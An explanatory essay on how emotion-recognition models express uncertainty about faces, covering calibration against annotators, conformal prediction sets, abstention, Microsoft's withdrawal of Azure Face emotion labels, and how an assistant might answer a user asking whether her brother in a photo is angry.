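A developer who had the 100 people's reports of how they felt could correct the model to output 30% instead of 70%. But the correction would hold only where about the same share of people are angry, because the same scowl is less likely to mean anger where fewer people are angry.

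Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 10% of the people at a dinner are angry, a program that assigns everyone a 10% chance of being angry, without using their photographs, is perfectly calibrated to their feelings but can't identify who is angry.

Judging a model against observers still requires choosing between the majority's answer and any one person's. If seven out of ten people would call the brother angry, the majority label is "angry". A model that is 100% confident in "angry" will always match that label, but a randomly chosen person would agree with it only 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a model's confidence using majority labels makes it overconfident about ambiguous cases. In the paper's simulation, the usual correction cut the calibration error against majority labels from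 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against a randomly chosen annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%.

Tao and colleagues found that fitting the correction to one randomly chosen annotator's answer per picture worked as well as using everyone's answers. Over many pictures like the brother's, about 70% of the randomly chosen answers will be "angry", so the model learns the right figure. They tested this on ordinary photographs, sentences and skin lesions rather than faces, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the subject. They call the random annotator's answer the "true label", though for a face it would still be somebody else's opinion of what the person feels.

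### Learning from all the votes

Developers can also train a model on annotators' disagreement from the start. *DFEW*, a collection of about 16,000 film clips, includes ten annotators' votes on each clip. Most developers keep only the winning label, so they treat a clip with a 6–2–2 split the same as one with a unanimous vote.

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, trained a model on the number of votes people gave each emotion. Earlier methods trained on vote shares, which leave out how sure the model should be about the split. Suppose 1 person votes for sad, 2 for neutral and 7 for angry. Two models might both predict a split of 10%, 20% and 70%, with one nearly certain of it and the other allowing that the next panel might vote quite differently. A method that compares only the shares gives both models a perfect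 score.

The team instead calculated how probable the actual votes were under each model, representing the model's belief with one number per emotion. The numbers (1, 2, 7) and (10, 20, 70) both imply shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, but the larger numbers imply more certainty. The first model gives the observed votes a probability of about 5.6% and the second about 10.8%, so training favours the more certain model if clips like this one reliably split that way, and the less certain one if they don't.

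The same network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.052 when trained on vote shares and 0.036 when trained with the new method. Four public models had ECEs between 0.09 and 0.16. The difference was largest for the clips that annotators disagreed about most, where the public models were most overconfident. Their ECE reached 0.28 on these clips, compared with 0.07 for the new model. The new model chose the majority label 71.8% of the time, less often than the best public model (76%).

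Wang and colleagues also trained part of the model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a new clip. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the actual disagreement. So an assistant could warn the sister, with moderate accuracy, when people would disagree about what her brother's face shows.

A model that gave percentages for a person's emotions would need to say exactly what they meant. "60% anger, 40% sadness" could mean that six in ten observers would choose anger, that the model is 60% sure that one correct label is anger, or that the person feels a mixture of the two. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, favour mixtures. They compare choosing one emotion for a face to being forced to call a cyan object either blue or green.

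Researchers relabelled AffectNet by converting each picture's valence and arousal scores into probabilities for a range of emotion words. To check the result, they had 22 people rate 126 pictures with sliders. The converted scores and the human ratings gave similar average probabilities for each emotion, though people saw more contempt and fear. Similar averages don't show that the probabilities are accurate for any particular picture. Most AffectNet pictures have only one annotator, so no formula can recover how much others would have disagreed.

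General language models may also be poor at estimating how much people disagree. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier study of text cited by Inoshita and Ueno, found that the labels these models generate don't reproduce the spread of human answers. If an assistant tells the sister that "about 60% of people would say he's angry", the label may therefore be reasonable but the percentage invented.

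### Sets of labels, and no label

A model can also list several labels and promise that the right one is usually among them. The method is called conformal prediction, and its simplest version works like this:

1. Take some labelled pictures that the model hasn't learned from, say 99.
2. For each picture, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
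3. To include the correct label 90% of the time, sort the scores from low to high and take number (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new picture, list every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the model gives the brother 0.55 for anger, 0.25 for neutral and 0.12 for sadness, the list is "angry or neutral".

The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model produces longer lists. But it requires the new pictures to resemble the 99, as *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) explains when it applies the method to voices. The guarantee is also an average, so the lists could include the right label for 97% of smiling faces and only 70% of frightened ones.

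Hagos and Lundström tried three versions of the method on a collection of faces with about nine annotators per picture. The eight models' top labels were right 83% of the time on average. The method's lists averaged 1.5 to 2.3 labels and included the right one 94% to 96% of the time. That is a decent result, since users get far fewer wrong answers in exchange for sometimes getting more than one label.

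The length of a list was a poor guide to human disagreement, though. Its rank correlation with the number of different labels people had given a face was between 0.17 and 0.41, while its correlation with the model's own entropy was between 0.79 and 0.94. A long list therefore mostly shows that the model was unsure.

As in most of this research, the "right" label is the one annotators chose. A developer could run the same procedure with people's own reports of what they felt, and the guarantee would then apply to feelings. But the lists would probably have to include most of the emotions for most faces. Such a program would be hard to sell, but its lists would fairly summarize what a face alone can establish.

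*EmoRouter* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the lists to decide when a model needs more evidence. Its program labels the emotion in a line of conversation from the words alone, and adds the voice and then the video only if the list has more than one label. This cut processing time by at least two-thirds without making the labels less accurate overall. But on one set of conversations, a model matched the annotators slightly less often with words, voice and video than with words alone, and it got 28% of the lines wrong whatever it received. When no label is probable enough to make the list, the program answers with its most probable label anyway. Yu and colleagues say that their final system no longer has a formal guarantee, because they tuned it on the same data that they used to calibrate it.

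Finally, a model can decline to answer. Wang and colleagues combined four warning signs to decide which clips a model should skip: predicted disagreement among annotators, too little similar evidence, a poor picture, and predictions that changed between parts of the clip. When the model labelled every clip, about 28% of its labels were wrong. When it skipped the fifth of the clips with the worst warning signs, it got 19% of the rest wrong, compared with 21.5% when it chose which to skip by its ordinary confidence score. On a different collection of clips, it still got 41% of the rest wrong after skipping a fifth.

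They also tested the model on clips labelled with four emotions it had never learned. It declined 41% of them and gave the other 59% labels that could only be wrong. However, they seem right to let the model report the predicted split, rather than decline, when a clip is clear but the model predicts that people will disagree about it.

### Relief at 7, 0, 0 and 3

These outputs can be very different for the same face. The four experts rated one EmoNet-Face-HQ portrait 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief. Hallmen and colleagues gave the portrait to Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, and it wrote a list of ten emotions, with relief at 4. When they asked it separately whether the face expressed relief, the probability of "yes" was 0.066.

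| Possible output | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|
| The most common rating, 0 | There is no relief in this face |
| The average rating, 2.5 | There is some relief, and observers roughly agree |
| Gemma's written rating, 4 | There is a moderate amount of relief |
| Gemma's probability of "yes", 6.6% | Hardly anyone would see relief |
| "Two of four experts saw relief, one of them very strongly" | Observers disagree completely |
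| No answer | Nothing, including that observers disagree |

A model trained to minimise squared error will predict 2.5 or something close to it. That prediction's average squared distance from the four ratings is 8.25, compared with 10.5 for a prediction of 4 and 14.5 for a prediction of 0. But no expert gave 2.5, and it would also be the best prediction if two experts had given 2 and the other two had given 3.

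Gemma's probabilities aren't calibrated to the experts either. Three of the four experts saw some gratitude in the portrait, and Gemma gave gratitude a probability of 76%, which matches well. Three also saw some elation, but Gemma gave it only 1.1%. The low probabilities are still useful for ranking portraits, since the one for relief was higher than for 89% of the other portraits. But a user who read "6.6%" as the share of observers who saw an emotion would be badly misled.

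The sentence about the four experts is the best of these outputs, but it depends on having four experts' judgments. For a new photograph, a model would have to predict how experts would split. In the brother's case, it would also have to allow for doubt about what the person feels. That doubt doesn't arise for the woman in the generated portrait, because she has no feelings.

### What developers allow

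In the best-documented decision by a developer, Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop offering emotion labels through Azure Face, a service that other companies build into their products. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave three reasons, which Canal Meio quotes: experts don't agree on a definition of emotions; the inferences may not generalise across uses, regions and groups of people; and the technology raises privacy concerns.

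Expressing uncertainty better would not solve any of these problems. Microsoft's earlier emotion software already gave a confidence score for each emotion, and the scores didn't address them.

When Microsoft withdrew emotion detection, it also withdrew the detection of smiles, gender, age, hair and makeup. Including smiles was odd, because a smile is a movement that anyone can check in the picture. Microsoft kept the technology in Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to people with visual impairments, according to Fortune (2022). Blind users therefore still have both the well-supported smile detection and the doubtful emotion detection that companies lost.

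Some researchers thought Microsoft had promised less than the headlines suggested. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the withdrawal applied only to Azure Face, and that Microsoft had otherwise promised only to analyse such systems carefully. Microsoft also began requiring companies to apply for access to its facial recognition tools and explain what they wanted them for. Unlike the withdrawal, this rule depends on the customer's purpose rather than on what the software can do.

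Amazon still offers emotion labels. Its documentation warns developers that the labels do not establish a person's inner emotional state, but the people whose faces the developers' products score will probably never see this warning.

General models readily name emotions when researchers ask them to. Gemma rated ten emotions in the portrait, and GPT-4o and Gemini have labelled thousands of faces and video clips in other tests. The prompts required labels, usually in a fixed format with no room for a caveat. These results show that the models can produce an answer, but they are weaker evidence of what an assistant would say to the sister, which depends on its instructions and her wording.

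### Four answers to the sister

A developer could have the assistant give any of these answers to "Is he angry?":

1. Name an emotion: "Yes, he's angry."
2. Hedge: "He may be angry, but it's hard to be sure."
3. Describe the movements and offer several readings: "His brows are lowered and his lips are pressed together. Many people would take that for anger, but people also look like this when they're concentrating or confused. What was happening at the time?"
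4. Decline: "It isn't possible to tell what someone feels from a photograph."

Naming an emotion is the right policy for a cartoon character, or for an actor in a film still if the user wants to know what the scene is meant to convey. Naming the brother's emotion makes a claim about what he feels that the photograph can't support, though a hurried user probably wants that answer.

If a woman sends a model a picture of her brother and asks how he feels, "He may be angry" is more honest than "He is angry", but she can't tell from it what is uncertain. If the picture is blurred, she should send another one. If people would disagree about the face, she could ask someone else who was there. If the face is weak evidence of the feeling, she should ask her brother. "He may be angry" fits all three cases, and it could mean a probability of 5% or 95%.

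An honest assistant would have to warn users about nearly every photograph that faces may not reveal feelings, and users would probably learn to skip the warning. Warnings about blur or disagreement among observers give users new information because both vary from one photograph to the next. A developer could avoid repeating the warning about feelings by having the assistant describe how people would read the face. "Many people would take that for anger" doesn't need the warning because it makes no claim about what the person feels.

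Describing the face is useful mainly because the user can check each part of the answer, the assistant doesn't claim to know more than it does, and it ends by asking for the evidence that would help most. If she replies that he was reading the bill, the assistant learns more than it could from his brows.

The policy takes three sentences to answer a yes-or-no question, and it can become as uninformative as the hedge if every frown gets the same list of alternatives. A good answer would offer readings that fit the scene and drop the alternatives when there is little doubt. If everyone at the table is laughing at a joke, "he looks amused" is enough, because amusement is more closely linked to its expected expression than other emotions are. The assistant might also describe the facial movements incorrectly, though the sister can check the picture herself.

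An assistant that declines to say what a person feels avoids claiming knowledge it lacks, but it also withholds things it can describe, such as lowered brows. The user may then turn to another program that says "angry" without any qualification. Declining makes much more sense when the user has power over the person in the picture. An assistant that receives 40 frames from job interviews and a request to rank the applicants by temperament should refuse, and offer to compare their answers to the questions instead. It can't always tell who is asking, but a request to score or rank people is a fairly good clue that the user has such power.

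### Users who can't check the face

Blind users have the strongest case against an assistant declining to answer or answering vaguely. The sister can see her brother's face and wants a second opinion, but a blind woman at the same table can't see his expression to compare it with the assistant's answer. An assistant that lectures her about the science of emotion each time she asks is not much help.

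A wrong label would also mislead her most, because she can't check it by looking. A sighted user who reads "angry" can see that he is squinting at the candles. So it seems a mistake to give blind users the bare emotion labels that Microsoft thought too unreliable for companies, but a bigger mistake to give them nothing. The third policy suits her well if the assistant keeps its answers short. "He's frowning and looking at his plate" is quicker to listen to than a hedge, and she can combine it with his tone of voice, which she may judge better than the assistant does.

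Some autistic people find it hard to tell what others would read into a face, and a list of movements may be the least useful answer for them. They may already know that a man's brows are lowered and want to know how people usually interpret that. The assistant could put the perceived emotion first, for example, "Most people would think he looks annoyed." This answers their question, and a developer can test the claim by showing photographs to a panel.

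A setting could let users choose how much description they want and whether it comes before or after the likely reading. It shouldn't let them make the model present a perceived emotion as a felt one, since "most people would think he looks annoyed" is only a few words longer than "he's annoyed".

### Do people make better decisions?

Expressing uncertainty helps someone make a decision only if it could change what they do. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to ask her brother what's wrong. If he isn't angry, asking causes a moment's awkwardness, a harm we can score as 1. If he is angry and she ignores it, the harm is 4. If p is the probability that he is angry, she should ask when 4p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%. A model that estimates 70% when the true probability is 30% still leads her to the right choice, because both are above 20%. If the two mistakes were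 equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the same overconfident estimate would lead her to ask when she shouldn't.

This favours giving calibrated numbers to people who know the consequences of their mistakes, if the numbers are calibrated to the right thing. Some evidence suggests that people can use such information. Hagos and Lundström cite user studies in which lists of possible labels from conformal prediction helped people make better decisions with software.

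*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials by Jesse Cresswell, one of its co-authors, and others, in which people used such lists as decision aids. When the researchers adjusted the lists to include the right answer equally often for every group of people, the lists helped with some groups more than others. Liu and colleagues explain that a method can include the right answer 90% of the time for every group by giving short, informative lists for one group and long, unhelpful ones for another.

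Emotion software is likely to have this problem, because commercial systems have identified older adults' expressions less accurately than younger adults' in tests. To include the right label equally often for both groups, the software might have to say "happy" for a young woman and "happy, neutral or sad" for an older one. Liu and colleagues ran further experiments with language models in place of human decision makers, after checking that the models produced the same pattern as the trials. They found that benefits were more equal when the lists were of equal length, while equal accuracy often made the benefits less equal.

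These trials tested lists of labels, so they don't show how many people ignore a verbal hedge such as "may". They also scored decisions against a known right answer. If that answer is an annotator's label, a list that helps people choose it helps them agree with the annotator, not necessarily identify what the person felt. The developer of an AI assistant would need a different experiment. The developer could show people photographs of their friends with a bare label, a hedged label, a description or no answer, ask what they would do next, and then ask the friends how they had felt.

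### Uncertainty as an excuse

A seller can also use uncertainty to defend a tool that doesn't work. When critics say that a scowl is poor evidence of anger, the seller can reply that the software gives only probabilities. That would be a fair reply if the probabilities were about anger. But if the developer has compared them only with annotators' labels, "70% angry" estimates how likely annotators are to label the face angry, not how likely the person is to be angry.

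A buyer can test the defence by asking the seller what the 70% is a percentage of. If 70% of the people who got this score in a setting like the buyer's said they were angry, the buyer can read the figure as the chance that a person is angry. The buyer can't read it that way if it is only the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark.

Calibrated probabilities can still do harm, depending on who uses them. Suppose an employer has 200 applicants, and software calibrated to what people actually feel gives one of them a 40% chance of being angry and most of the others 8%. The software's report is correct that the first applicant probably isn't angry. But the employer has 199 other people to choose from and no reason to take the risk, so the applicant loses the job over a feeling she probably didn't have. Adding a caveat to every score wouldn't change the order of the list. To protect her, the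 software would have to give the employer no score at all.
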